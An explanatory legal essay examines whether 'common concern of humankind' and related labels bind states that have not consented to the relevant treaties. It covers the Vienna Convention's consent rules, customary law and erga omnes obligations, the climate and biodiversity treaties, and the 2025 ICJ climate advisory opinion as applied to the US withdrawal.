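# Common concern of humankind and the duties of states that have not consented

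## What do common concern and common heritage mean, and why does consent matter?

Common concern of humankind is a label for a problem that affects all states and needs joint action, even where its causes lie within national borders. The treaties on climate change and biological diversity use the term. Common heritage of humankind is a status for places or resources that no state may own and that must be used for everyone's benefit. The deep seabed is the best-known example. Both phrases refer to all of humanity, but international law generally binds a state only to what it has accepted. Lawyers therefore disagree about what, if anything, the labels require of a state that never joined the relevant treaty or has left it. The answer is also relevant to advanced artificial intelligence, because a declaration that its risks are a common concern would matter most for states that refuse to sign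 an AI agreement.

The United States is a current example. It is the second-largest emitter of greenhouse gases and the largest historical one, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. It belonged to both main climate treaties, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, which states negotiated under the convention. On 27 January 2025 it gave notice that it was leaving the Paris Agreement, with effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), a notice from the treaty's depositary (the office that keeps its formal records). Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* reports that President Trump then ordered withdrawal from the Framework Convention in a memorandum of 7 January 2026, after a review of all US treaties and memberships. No country had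 left that convention before. The United States took the formal step on 27 February 2026 and will leave on 27 February 2027, according to a second depositary notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

Until the later date, the United States remains a party to the Framework Convention and is bound by its fairly light duties. Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg (2026), in *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty*, point out that the convention sets a goal of stabilising greenhouse gases at a safe level without requiring the country to cut fossil fuels or pollution. It does require an annual inventory of emissions, and the administration had already skipped one. Withdrawal ends these duties for the future but does not erase earlier breaches. The United States no longer has to submit the successive national climate plans required of parties to the Paris Agreement.

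The US federal government stayed away from COP31, the UN climate summit of November 2026, but *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) described venues full of US lawmakers, governors and former officials who promised a return to the Paris Agreement. Such political signals do not change the country's legal position. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) noted that the visit of an 18-member House delegation left that position unchanged. The harder question is which duties remain once both exits are complete, and the answer depends on how states acquire duties.

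### The consent rule

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules for treaties. Under its Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state (one that is not a party to it) without that state's consent. A commentary on the provision, *Article 34*, calls this the negative side of the principle that parties must keep their agreements, and traces it to the sovereignty and independence of states. If thirty states could impose duties on a thirty-first without its consent, they would be acting as its legislature, and international law has no general legislature.

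The kind of consent required depends on whether the parties want to give an outsider an obligation or a right. Under Article 35, an obligation arises only if the parties intend to create it and the outsider expressly accepts it in writing. Rights are easier to confer because, under Article 36, the law presumes that the outsider agrees until something indicates the contrary. Article 37 limits later changes. For example, the parties cannot take back a right they meant to be irrevocable unless its holder consents. So the members of a climate treaty could open their monitoring data to a non-party with little formality, but they could not impose an emissions limit on it without its express written acceptance.

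The same rule applies to a common concern clause. The parties to the Framework Convention acknowledge in its preamble that climate change is a common concern of humankind. That acknowledgement is part of a treaty, so it cannot bind a state that has not joined. It affects even the parties only indirectly, because a preamble serves mainly as context for interpreting the articles that follow.

Two further provisions qualify this. Article 38 leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule comes to bind a third state as custom. Under Article 43, a state that withdraws from a treaty keeps any duty it would have under international law independently of the treaty. The United States, for example, signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but never ratified it, so the convention's rules bind it only to the extent that they are custom.

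### Custom and the persistent objector

Custom is unwritten international law, which forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required. The usual guide to identifying it is a set of sixteen conclusions by the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019) reproduces the conclusions, and the Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) explains the reasoning behind them.

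Anyone who claims that a customary rule exists must separately prove a general practice and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires the practice. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old. Diplomatic statements and legislation count as practice, as does physical conduct. Even a uniform practice may be no more than a habit if states don't believe the law requires it, and the International Law Commission calls belief without practice "mere aspiration".

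Two cases before the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, show how a claim of customary law can fail for lack of either legal conviction or sufficient state practice. In 1960 the Court considered whether Portugal had a right to move troops and armed police across Indian territory to reach its enclaves there. Portugal argued that India had always given permission. The Court replied that having to ask for permission meant Portugal had no right to pass, so the long practice had created no duty for India. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court saw a legal conviction against their use beginning to form, but the practice of deterrence remained strong, and it found no customary rule that specifically prohibited their use.

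Labels such as common concern are more prone to the second kind of failure, because a government gives up little by voting for a declaration that a problem concerns everyone. The International Law Commission notes in its commentary that a state's practice is better evidence that it believes itself bound when the practice places a heavy burden on the state or runs against its clear interests. The Commission also concluded that a resolution of an international organisation cannot by itself create a rule of customary law, although it can be evidence of one or help one to develop.

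Treaties can contribute more to customary law. A treaty may write down a customary rule that already exists, settle one that is still emerging, or lead to a later practice that states come to accept as law. None of these effects is automatic. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that a treaty method for drawing seabed boundaries bound West Germany, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. The Court looked for extensive and virtually uniform practice, including by the states whose interests the rule specially affected, and for signs that those states thought the law required it, but did not find enough of either. Wide membership of a treaty can make custom harder to detect, because parties that follow the rule may only be complying with the treaty.

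A customary rule binds every state, including those that said nothing while it was forming. Silence can even help establish the rule, if a state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Such silence is a much weaker form of consent than signing a treaty. The main exception is for persistent objectors, which are states that objected openly and consistently while the rule was forming.

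The conditions for exemption are strict. Most importantly, the state must object before the rule has formed, because there is no exception for a state that changes its mind later. It must state its objection clearly to other states; objecting only at home does not count. It must also repeat the objection whenever silence would suggest acceptance, and it must prove that it qualifies. If it drops the objection, the rule binds it. The International Law Commission gives the example of states that opposed a territorial sea of twelve nautical miles while that limit was gaining acceptance. If enough states had opposed the limit, there would have been no general practice and therefore no rule.

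Leaving a treaty is a poor substitute for an objection of this kind. A notice of withdrawal from the Framework Convention ends treaty duties, but it does not identify a customary rule that the United States rejects. It would also come too late to object to a rule that formed before 2026. Withdrawal could have some effect on a rule that is still forming, both as the start of a record of objection and as state practice contrary to the rule. Its effect therefore depends on how much climate law had already become custom, a question the International Court of Justice addressed in its 2025 advisory opinion.

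### What the three labels cover

Calling something a "common concern" or "common heritage" in a treaty preamble or a resolution does not by itself bind states that have not consented. *Striking a balance between local and global interests* (Starrenburg, 2024) describes the process these labels share, in which states designate an issue as a common interest and so move it from one state's own affairs into cooperation between states. The labels differ a good deal in how far they limit sovereignty.

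Common concern applies to a problem, wherever its causes and effects lie. Once climate change is a common concern, a state keeps its authority over a coal-fired power station on its territory, but it can no longer dismiss foreign criticism of the station's emissions as interference in a purely domestic matter.

Common heritage goes further than common concern because it governs who may own something. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives this status to the Area (the seabed and its subsoil beyond national jurisdiction) and its resources. The 1979 Moon Agreement does the same for the Moon. No state may claim sovereignty over such a place, and the benefits of its use are to be shared. Whether the seabed rules bind states that are not parties to the 1982 convention is disputed.

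A third phrase, "province of all mankind", comes from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and describes an activity, the exploration and use of outer space. States are to carry it out for the benefit of all countries, and all states are free to take part. A separate article of the treaty forbids states to appropriate outer space, so that ban does not depend on the phrase.

| Label | What it applies to | What it does to sovereignty | Treaties that use it |
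|---|---|---|---|
| Common concern of humankind | A problem, such as climate change or the loss of biological diversity | States keep authority over their territory and resources, but the problem is no longer a purely domestic matter | Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992); Convention on Biological Diversity (1992); Paris Agreement (2015) |
| Common heritage of humankind | A place and its resources, such as the Area or the Moon | No state may claim sovereignty or ownership there | Moon Agreement (1979); UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) |
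| Province of all mankind | An activity: the exploration and use of outer space | All states may take part; a separate article forbids appropriation | Outer Space Treaty (1967); Moon Agreement (1979) |

A treaty's wording does not always show whether it concerns common heritage or common concern. The World Heritage Convention of 1972 uses the word "heritage", but the monuments and natural sites it protects mostly lie inside states and stay under their sovereignty. In substance, it treats their protection as a common concern.

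All three labels refer to humankind, which raises the question of who may act for it. According to Starrenburg, scholars generally agree that humanity is not an independent subject of international law, and some prefer to describe states as its trustees. Humankind therefore cannot bring a claim itself, and a state has to do so in its place. Starrenburg also reports that members of a school known as Third World Approaches to International Law object to such universal language as an extension of imperial power. If they are right that a few states tend to speak for everyone, the consent rule has a further justification, because it protects weaker states from duties that others write in humanity's name. But the rule protects any state that withholds consent, which in the climate case is the largest historical emitter.

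### Having a duty, owing it to someone and enforcing it

Lawyers often call obligations about matters of general concern *erga omnes*, Latin for "towards all". The phrase refers to those to whom a state owes a duty it already has, though it is easy to misread as "binding on all".

Suppose a factory in one state, Arvenia, poisons a river that flows into a neighbouring state, Belmora. Customary international law obliges states to prevent activities on their territory from seriously harming other states, so Arvenia owes Belmora a duty. Enforcing that duty is a separate matter. Belmora might bring a case, if a court has jurisdiction, or take a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act (such as suspending a trade agreement) meant to induce Arvenia to stop.

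Now suppose that the factory's waste goes straight into the high seas and harms no state's territory, so Belmora has suffered no injury of its own. If Arvenia's duty to protect the high seas is an obligation *erga omnes*, Belmora and every other state may still complain. That status increases the number of states that may complain but does not change what Arvenia must do.

Suppose finally that Belmora has joined a treaty that requires all factories to fit a particular filter. Arvenia has not joined, and custom does not require the filter. Belmora cannot bind Arvenia to the filter rule by arguing that clean seas concern everyone and that the rule therefore holds *erga omnes*. That term describes to whom a duty is owed, so Belmora must first show, from a treaty or from custom, that Arvenia has a duty to fit the filter.

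The modern use of the term goes back to *Barcelona Traction*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1970. Belgium had sued Spain over losses to Belgian shareholders in a company registered in Canada, and the Court held that Belgium could not bring the claim. In its judgment, the Court distinguished duties that a state owes to another particular state, for example over the treatment of foreign investors, from duties towards the international community as a whole. It said the rights behind the second kind are so important that "all States can be held to have a legal interest in their protection". Its examples were the prohibitions of aggression and genocide and the basic rights of the human person, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination.

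In the same passage, the Court called such obligations the concern of all states, which resembles the phrase "common concern of humankind". But the Court was discussing prohibitions that states already had to respect, and it inferred every state's legal interest from the importance of the rights those prohibitions protect. It did not infer a new prohibition from a shared interest. *Barcelona Traction* therefore gives no direct support to some scholars' view that common concern should generate duties by itself.

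An obligation *erga omnes partes* works the same way within a smaller group. Each party to a treaty owes it to all the others, so any party may complain of a breach even if the breach did not harm it. On this basis the Court allowed Belgium to pursue Senegal under the Convention against Torture in 2012, and The Gambia to pursue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention in 2022. Senegal and Myanmar were parties to the conventions invoked against them. The Court's reasoning concerned who could bring a claim against them, and would not by itself bind a non-party to either treaty.

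Which obligations belong in these categories is unsettled. Asada's proposal for the International Law Commission to study the subject, *Identification and legal consequences of obligations erga omnes in international law*, lists the criteria among the open questions. The Court has relied chiefly on the common interest of the parties, though it has also pointed to the importance of the rights involved and has twice remarked that otherwise there would often be no state able to bring a claim. Judge Xue Hanqin objected that one could find a common interest in many other treaties, including those on disarmament and the environment. Her objection matters for the parties to climate treaties, who might be answerable to far more states than they expected, but it does not change the position of a state that has joined none of those treaties.

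Obligations *erga omnes* also overlap with peremptory norms (*jus cogens*), which are rules that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exception and as changeable only by a later rule of the same rank. All peremptory norms give rise to obligations *erga omnes*, but it is widely thought that some obligations *erga omnes* do not come from peremptory norms. Asada notes that the Commission has cited certain rules of common heritage regimes as examples.

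The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, so a state entitled to complain may find no court that can hear it. When Portugal sued Australia over East Timor, the Court agreed in 1995 that self-determination is a right *erga omnes*, but it declined to rule on the claim because it would have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which was not a party to the case. In 2006 it dismissed a claim by the Democratic Republic of the Congo against Rwanda that included genocide, because Rwanda had not consented to its jurisdiction, even though the prohibition of genocide is both peremptory and *erga omnes*. Outside court, a state that has suffered no injury may still call on the wrongdoer to stop, but lawyers still dispute whether it may also take countermeasures.

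## What force has common concern had in the climate and biodiversity treaties?

The phrase "common concern" came into UN practice as a replacement for the stronger "common heritage". In the autumn of 1988, Malta proposed that the General Assembly declare the climate part of the common heritage of mankind, the status Malta had sought for the deep seabed two decades earlier. During the negotiations "heritage" became "concern", and on 6 December the Assembly adopted resolution 43/53, which recognised climate change as a common concern of mankind because climate is essential to life on earth. The University of Malta's *A Legal Doctrine owing its origins to the Department of International Law* credits the idea to David Attard, the department's founding head, though the university has an interest in that claim.

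Kirgis (1990), in *Standing to Challenge Human Endeavors That Could Change the Climate*, called the resolution "ultrasoft law", only a little way along the scale from non-law to law. Malta had wanted a declaration, which in UN practice is a solemn instrument for principles of special importance, but the Assembly adopted an ordinary resolution. The paragraph on common concern also does not prescribe any conduct. Still, the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, and the only two statements that followed, from the European Community and Malta, strongly supported it, so there is little sign that governments were hiding reservations.

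In Kirgis's view, the main effect of the label was to make climate change a legitimate subject of international regulation. At the Stockholm environment conference of 1972, governments had only recommended that a state consult "other interested States" about activities that might appreciably affect the climate, but after 1988 every state had an interest. Kirgis admitted that this effect was small, since a problem that by its nature crosses borders hardly needs a label to justify international rules. He therefore also inferred that states owe whatever climate obligations they have *erga omnes*, so any state may complain without showing special harm to itself.

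The inference adds states that might complain, but it creates no new duty. Kirgis also doubted that the label "common concern" would entitle every state to invoke every climate treaty rule. And he saw a risk in universal standing. If all states may object to climate-damaging conduct, their silence may count as acquiescence. A low-lying island state that waited to object until the sea reached its own coast might then lose its right to complain.

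In December 1990 the UN Environment Programme convened legal experts in Malta to work out what common concern implied. According to *La humanidad como catalizadora de obligaciones omnium et erga omnes* (García San José, 2022), they identified a spatial aspect, which is the cooperation of all states on matters equally important to all, and a temporal aspect, which is the long-term effects on future generations.

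### Why states preferred "concern" to "heritage"

Kirgis presumed that the negotiators of resolution 43/53 wanted to avoid the argument over common heritage, which had become politically charged in the seabed and outer-space debates. They probably also wanted to protect states' control over their own territory. Declaring that nobody may own the deep seabed takes no land from any government, because the seabed lies outside every state. But a government that accepted common heritage status for the forests and power stations within its borders would put its own authority over them in doubt.

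The best evidence for this motive comes from the history of crop seeds. In 1983 members of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization adopted a non-binding undertaking that treated plant genetic resources (the seeds and other plant material that breeders use) as a heritage of mankind that should be freely available. Developing countries, where much of this material originates, objected that foreign companies could collect it for free and then sell protected varieties back to them. In 1991 the organisation's members agreed that the heritage concept was subject to each state's sovereignty over its plant genetic resources. The binding treaty they negotiated in 2001 called these resources a "common concern of all countries", because every country depends on plants that originated elsewhere. Cottier points out in *The Prospects of Common Concern of Humankind in International Law* that even then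 the treaty's system of open exchange covered only 64 crops and forages and left most crops under national sovereignty.

The two conventions of 1992 both combine common concern with state sovereignty. In the preamble to the Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parties acknowledge a common concern, recall each state's sovereign right to exploit its own resources, and reaffirm state sovereignty in climate cooperation. In the preamble to the Convention on Biological Diversity, they affirm that the *conservation* of biological diversity is a common concern and, in the next paragraph, reaffirm that states have sovereign rights over their own biological resources. The parties share an interest in dealing with the problem, but neither treaty makes the climate or the species common property.

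### What a preamble can and cannot do

Both 1992 conventions and the Paris Agreement use the phrase "common concern of humankind" only in their preambles, not in the operative articles that set out what the parties must do. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to read a treaty's terms in their context, which includes the preamble, and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. A preamble can therefore affect how much an existing duty requires.

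A 1998 trade dispute shows how a preamble can affect the way a treaty is read. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged a US ban on imports of shrimp caught without devices that let sea turtles escape the nets. The United States relied on an exception in trade law for the conservation of "exhaustible natural resources", which its opponents took to mean resources such as minerals. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization held that the words also covered living species such as turtles, partly because the preamble to the organisation's founding agreement refers to sustainable development. The preamble therefore helped to widen an existing exception, although the United States still lost because it had applied the ban in a discriminatory way.

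A preamble can help interpret a treaty's operative rules, but it cannot create duties where there is no rule to interpret. In the *South West Africa* cases of 1966, the International Court of Justice described the preamble to the UN Charter as the moral and political basis for the provisions that follow it, and added that such considerations are not in themselves rules of law. The judgment was controversial for other reasons, and passed only on the president's casting vote, but this point is widely accepted. For a party to the Framework Convention, the common concern clause may support a more demanding reading of its duty to cooperate. A non-party has no duties under the convention for the clause to help interpret.

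The Paris Agreement repeats the acknowledgement that climate change is a common concern of humankind. The same paragraph says that parties *should* respect and consider their human rights obligations when they take climate action. This wording is a recommendation, and the parties already have those obligations. The International Court of Justice also referred to common concern in its 2025 opinion on climate change, but together with other sources of law.

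The label may have had more influence than this strictly legal account allows. Cottier writes that the acknowledgement in the Framework Convention supported, and perhaps triggered, an initial commitment to cooperate that led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. He also credits the equivalent words in the biodiversity convention with leading to national conservation policies and to the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement on access to genetic resources and sharing the benefits of their use. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the label, since states that wanted further agreements had other reasons to negotiate them. Each new agreement still needed new consent. The United States had joined in the acknowledgement as a party to the Framework Convention, and it signed the Kyoto Protocol, but it never ratified the protocol and so was never bound by its targets.

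Cottier attributes the limited results to a lack of reciprocity in these treaties. In a trade agreement, each government lowers its tariffs in return for access to the other's market. A government that cuts emissions pays for the cuts itself, while everyone benefits, including states that do nothing. Governments therefore have a reason to endorse common concern but leave the expense of acting on it to others, so Cottier wants to make it a binding principle.

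### The biodiversity convention and the United States

The operative articles of the Convention on Biological Diversity leave states more discretion than its preamble might suggest. Article 3 combines states' sovereign right to exploit their own resources with a responsibility to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond national jurisdiction. Article 5 requires parties to cooperate on areas beyond national jurisdiction and other matters of mutual interest, but only "as far as possible and as appropriate". The same qualification applies to the duties to plan for conservation and to set up protected areas. Article 15 leaves decisions on access to genetic resources to national governments.

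Even for a party to the Convention on Biological Diversity, common concern does not remove a forest from national control. If a party clears a large forest that holds several species found nowhere else, other parties may ask whether it has conserved them "as far as possible and as appropriate", and they may cite the preamble to argue for a strict reading of that phrase. They cannot claim a say in the decision on the ground that the species belong to humankind.

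The United States is the only UN member state that has not joined the convention. President George H. W. Bush declined to sign it at the Rio summit in 1992, mainly because of its operative articles on intellectual property and funding. President Clinton signed it in June 1993, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval the following year, but the full Senate never voted on it. The common concern clause was not an obstacle, probably because it required so little of states.

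If a US agency allowed the same kind of clearance on federal land, the preamble would not oblige it to stop. The United States has not accepted the treaty's duties on conservation planning or protected areas, and the label "common concern" cannot extend them to a non-party. The US signature adds only a limited obligation. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The signatory does not have to carry out the treaty in the meantime, and clearing one forest would be unlikely to breach Article 18.

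Customary law does impose a duty of prevention if the harm crosses a border. Article 3 largely repeats a principle that states adopted at Stockholm in 1972, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice confirmed that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction and control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control. If a US project threatened a wetland in Mexico or Canada, the United States would therefore have this duty whether or not it had joined the convention. The duty predates the common concern clause and does not depend on it.

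US conservation practice does not show that the label has become custom either. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, almost twenty years before the convention, and the country has a large system of national parks and wildlife refuges. But custom requires both practice and *opinio juris*, the belief that international law requires the practice. A government that protects wolves because a domestic statute requires it is not expressing that belief. Other states may still criticise the clearance on federal land as a matter of common concern, though they cannot show that it breaks a rule.

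### The atmosphere guidelines as a test of states' views

The International Law Commission's work on the protection of the atmosphere is the clearest evidence of how governments understand the phrase "common concern". The original plan, from 2011, was to prepare draft articles as the basis for a framework convention comparable to the law of the sea convention. But when the Commission took up the topic in 2013, it agreed to produce only guidelines, and neither to interfere with political negotiations on matters such as climate change nor to fill gaps in existing treaties.

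Shinya Murase, the Special Rapporteur (the member who prepares drafts on a topic), nevertheless proposed a guideline declaring the degradation of the atmosphere a common concern of humankind. The Commission deleted it in 2015, for reasons that Sánchez Castillo (2020) sets out in *International law and the sustainable governance of shared natural resources*. The Commission reported that the concept's legal consequences remained unclear at that stage in the law's development. Members doubted that state practice supported the concept and wanted its link with obligations *erga omnes* clarified. Some also questioned whether it suited air pollution that affects only two neighbouring states. In the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, some delegations called the concept vague and controversial.

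The Commission replaced "common concern of humankind" with a statement in the preamble that protecting the atmosphere was "a pressing concern of the international community as a whole". It intended this as a factual statement about the gravity of the problem, without normative content. But a few months later, states repeated the original phrase in the Paris Agreement.

Sánchez Castillo argued for restoring the classification as a common concern. Black carbon and some other air pollutants also warm the planet, so if climate change is a common concern, the pollution that contributes to it must be one too. The argument is persuasive about the classification, but it does not settle what legal consequences the classification has, which was the question that had worried the Commission.

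The International Law Commission's *Protection of the atmosphere* (2020) reproduces written comments from fourteen governments, one of them writing for all five Nordic countries, on the text that the Commission had provisionally adopted in 2018. Antigua and Barbuda, the Nordic countries, the Netherlands and Portugal asked for the phrase "common concern of humankind", and Germany thought it might be justified. Japan asked the Commission to reconsider its wording in view of the Paris Agreement. No government that commented on the preamble asked the Commission to keep the phrase out.

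The Netherlands considered the concept generally accepted and was unconvinced by the fear of what might follow from mentioning it in a preamble. The Nordic countries thought the Commission should clarify any unclear implications in its commentary. They also pointed out that the replacement phrase came from the Commission's criteria for choosing its own topics, a completely different context. Portugal went furthest, arguing that a normative statement was preferable to a merely factual one. Its argument offers some support for giving the phrase legal content, but it came from only one government and did not specify a duty that would follow.

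The United States opposed the project as a whole and wanted the Commission to reconsider whether to finish it. In its general comments, it singled out the guidelines on protecting the atmosphere, assessing environmental impact and cooperating, because each asserted that "States have the obligation" to act. It objected that documents called guidelines do not normally set out legal obligations. As with the biodiversity convention, the US government concentrated on the provisions that might require it to act, and it did not comment on the preamble.

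The International Law Commission restored the phrase in 2021. The final preamble in *Protection of the atmosphere* (2021) describes atmospheric pollution and atmospheric degradation as "a common concern of humankind". The commentary states that the expression identifies a problem on which the entire international community needs to cooperate, but that including it does not, as such, create rights and obligations, and that it does not entail obligations *erga omnes* in the context of the guidelines. The Commission accepted the label only after ruling out the legal consequences that had troubled its members in 2015.

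This contradicts Kirgis's inference that common concern by itself gives every state standing to complain. It does less to undermine García San José's view that obligations *erga omnes* are emerging from general principles of international law, with the idea of humanity as a catalyst. The Commission's denial covers only the effect of the phrase within its own guidelines, and the Commission acknowledges in its commentary that scholars disagree about the concept's scope and consequences. A duty to protect the atmosphere could still be owed *erga omnes* for another reason, such as the importance of the interests it protects.

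The duties in the guidelines also come from sources other than common concern. Guideline 3 states an obligation to protect the atmosphere by exercising due diligence, in accordance with the applicable rules of international law. Guideline 4 adds an obligation to ensure that the environmental impact of activities likely to cause significant harm is assessed, and guideline 8 adds an obligation to cooperate "as appropriate". The Commission kept the wording to which the United States had objected, and it addressed these guidelines to all states, not only the parties to a particular treaty. By contrast, guideline 11, on compliance, refers to the procedures in agreements to which states "are parties". A non-party could therefore have a duty of due diligence if custom supports one, but remain outside the reporting and review procedures that make such duties easier to monitor.

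When the Sixth Committee discussed the finished text in October 2021, Sweden welcomed the restored phrase on behalf of the Nordic countries, and Sierra Leone preferred it as the more established wording. The United Nations' *International Law Holds Us Together Even in Times of Peril*, a summary of the first day's debate, also records Colombia's warning that the guidelines were soft law and could not create legal obligations for states. The British statement (Berman, 2021, in *Report of the International Law Commission*) called the guidelines a potentially useful contribution and stressed the importance of existing international obligations, but did not mention common concern.

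Greece then introduced a draft resolution on the guidelines, and the General Assembly adopted it in December. The states that welcomed the phrase knew from the commentary that it created no rights or obligations as such, so their approval is poor evidence that they considered themselves legally bound by it. The case for a duty on non-parties has to rest on the customary rules behind guidelines 3, 4 and 8.

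## What did the World Court say about states outside the climate treaties?

On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice (often called the World Court) unanimously advised that customary international law obliges every state to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, whether or not it has joined the climate treaties (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). The judges referred to common concern several times, but they based the duties of states outside the treaties on older customary rules on preventing environmental harm and on cooperation.

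### What an advisory opinion can do

The Court's judgment in a dispute between states binds the parties, but an advisory opinion, which answers a legal question from the General Assembly or another authorised UN body, is not binding. The Court therefore does not need the consent of the states whose conduct is in question, so no government could stop it from considering the climate question by refusing to take part.

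Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, points out that advisory opinions, though not binding themselves, often clarify law that is. Customary international law binds states outside the climate treaties, and the opinion is strong evidence of what that law requires. A government may still argue that the Court misread the law, but it would have to persuade others that every judge was wrong.

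Law students in the Pacific began campaigning for the Court's opinion in 2019, and the government of Vanuatu then led the campaign. In March 2023 the General Assembly asked the Court what obligations states have to protect the climate system from emissions, and what legal consequences follow for states that have caused it significant harm.

Two other international courts had already given advisory opinions on climate change. IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026), an update to a legal casebook, lists the opinions of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in May 2024 and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in July 2025, along with a fourth request pending before the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. A commission of small island states requested the law of the sea tribunal's opinion, according to CISDL, a research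 centre on sustainable development law. The tribunal found that greenhouse gas emissions count as pollution of the marine environment under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so parties to the convention must act to control them. The United States never joined the convention, and the tribunal's reading of it cannot bind a non-party. The World Court's question was wider because it covered customary law as well as treaties.

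### The duty to prevent significant harm

The Court traced the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, in which the United States complained about fumes that drifted into Washington State from a smelter in Canada. In 1941 the arbitrators held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the Court described a general obligation to use all available means to avoid significant damage to another state's environment.

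The governments that took part in the climate proceedings generally accepted that this duty exists, but they disagreed about whether it covers climate change. Some argued that it concerns direct harm across a border, like the smelter's fumes, whereas climate change results from emissions that accumulate from everywhere. The Court relied on its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which had already applied the duty to areas beyond national control, and concluded that the duty extends to global environmental problems. A state may have the duty even if a single activity is insignificant in isolation or the state's own share of responsibility is hard to identify.

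Markus Gehring observes in *When Custom Binds All States* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the Court analysed only very briefly whether the duty exists and referred to its own earlier cases. It did not survey state practice and *opinio juris* afresh, as the International Law Commission's two-part test would suggest. This seems reasonable for the duty itself, which hardly anyone disputed, but less so for its extension to the climate. A non-party challenging the opinion would probably start there.

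The duty requires due diligence, so a state does not breach it merely because the climate keeps warming. The state must use all the means reasonably available, and do more as the harm becomes more probable or more serious. The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent" because the science has established the risk beyond dispute and all states face it.

In paragraphs 280 to 300, the Court set out what diligence involves. A state needs a working system of laws, administrative procedures and enforcement, with rules designed to achieve deep, rapid and sustained cuts in emissions. Those rules must cover private companies as well as public bodies. If a government leaves an oil company unregulated, the wrongful act is the government's own failure to regulate, so a claimant need not show that the company acted on the state's behalf. The state must also seek out scientific information,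 and it may not delay action because some uncertainty remains. The Court treated the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (the UN's climate science body) as the best available source of that information.

Some of the requirements are procedural. A state must assess the climate effects of particularly significant projects before they go ahead, though national law settles the details. It must sometimes notify and consult other states, especially about activities that significantly affect the collective effort. The Court gave the example of a change in policy on exploiting resources linked to emissions, which seems to include opening large new areas to drilling.

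Rich states must do more than poor ones, and the standard rises as a country develops. Current international standards are also relevant, including non-binding ones and some decisions of the conferences of the parties to the climate treaties. Those decisions may help determine what counts as diligent conduct by a non-party, even though it has no vote at the conferences. The Court did not say that custom requires a non-party to cut its emissions by any given percentage, and it acknowledged that applying the standard to a specific situation may be complex.

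### The duty to cooperate

Jahn and Suchantke describe prevention as an internal limit on a state's "carbon sovereignty" and cooperation as an external one. The Court cited several sources as evidence that the duty to cooperate is customary law: the UN Charter, the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states, the Stockholm and Rio environmental declarations, and related state practice. It added that uncoordinated efforts may achieve little and that environmental protection rests on shared interests and good faith.

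Paragraph 304 is the most important passage for a state that does not want to sign anything. The Court said there that states need not conclude treaties but must make good-faith efforts to arrive at appropriate forms of collective action. Treaties are a principal form of cooperation, but not the only one. However, the Court added that for climate change the duty to cooperate "requires agreement on forms of bona fide co-operation", and it gave those in the Paris Agreement as an example. A state may therefore decline a particular treaty, but it must still seek some form of agreement.

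The Court then made the duty more demanding by requiring states to cooperate to achieve concrete emission targets or a method for working out each state's contribution. States have some discretion over how they regulate emissions, but they may not present their efforts as purely voluntary and exempt from scrutiny. The Court also treated the two customary duties as a standard for judging whether existing treaties still serve their purpose or states need to negotiate further ones.

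A government that attends negotiations, shares its emissions data and proposes its own method for dividing up reductions could probably reject the final text without breaching this duty. One that ignores every invitation and publishes nothing about its plans would be hard to defend. Most real cases would fall between these two, and the Court gave no test for deciding when an effort is too weak to count as good faith.

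The Court also did not say whether leaving the climate treaties, or never joining them, is itself a breach of the duty to cooperate. Gehring calls this restraint understandable, since the judges had chosen not to apply the law to individual states. Paragraph 304 suggests that withdrawal alone is not a breach, because a state that need not conclude a treaty can hardly have a customary duty to stay in one, and both the Framework Convention and the Paris Agreement allow withdrawal. Withdrawal would be much harder to reconcile with the duty if the state did not cooperate in some other way.

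### The burden on non-parties

In paragraphs 309 to 315, the Court considered how the climate treaties relate to customary law. Some governments had argued that the treaties, as the more specialised law, displace the general rules (an argument known as *lex specialis*). The Court found no inconsistency between the two and applied both. If it had accepted the argument, the customary duties would have mattered much less.

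The Court considered that the climate treaties, and states' practice in carrying them out, help to show what custom requires. Full compliance with the treaties in good faith therefore suggests, for the time being, that a state substantially complies with its customary duties, but does not guarantee it. Four judges stressed this limit in a joint declaration. According to *In a general manner* (Papadaki 2026), the customary duties are broader than the treaty duties, so a party to the Paris Agreement could satisfy the treaty and still fall short of custom.

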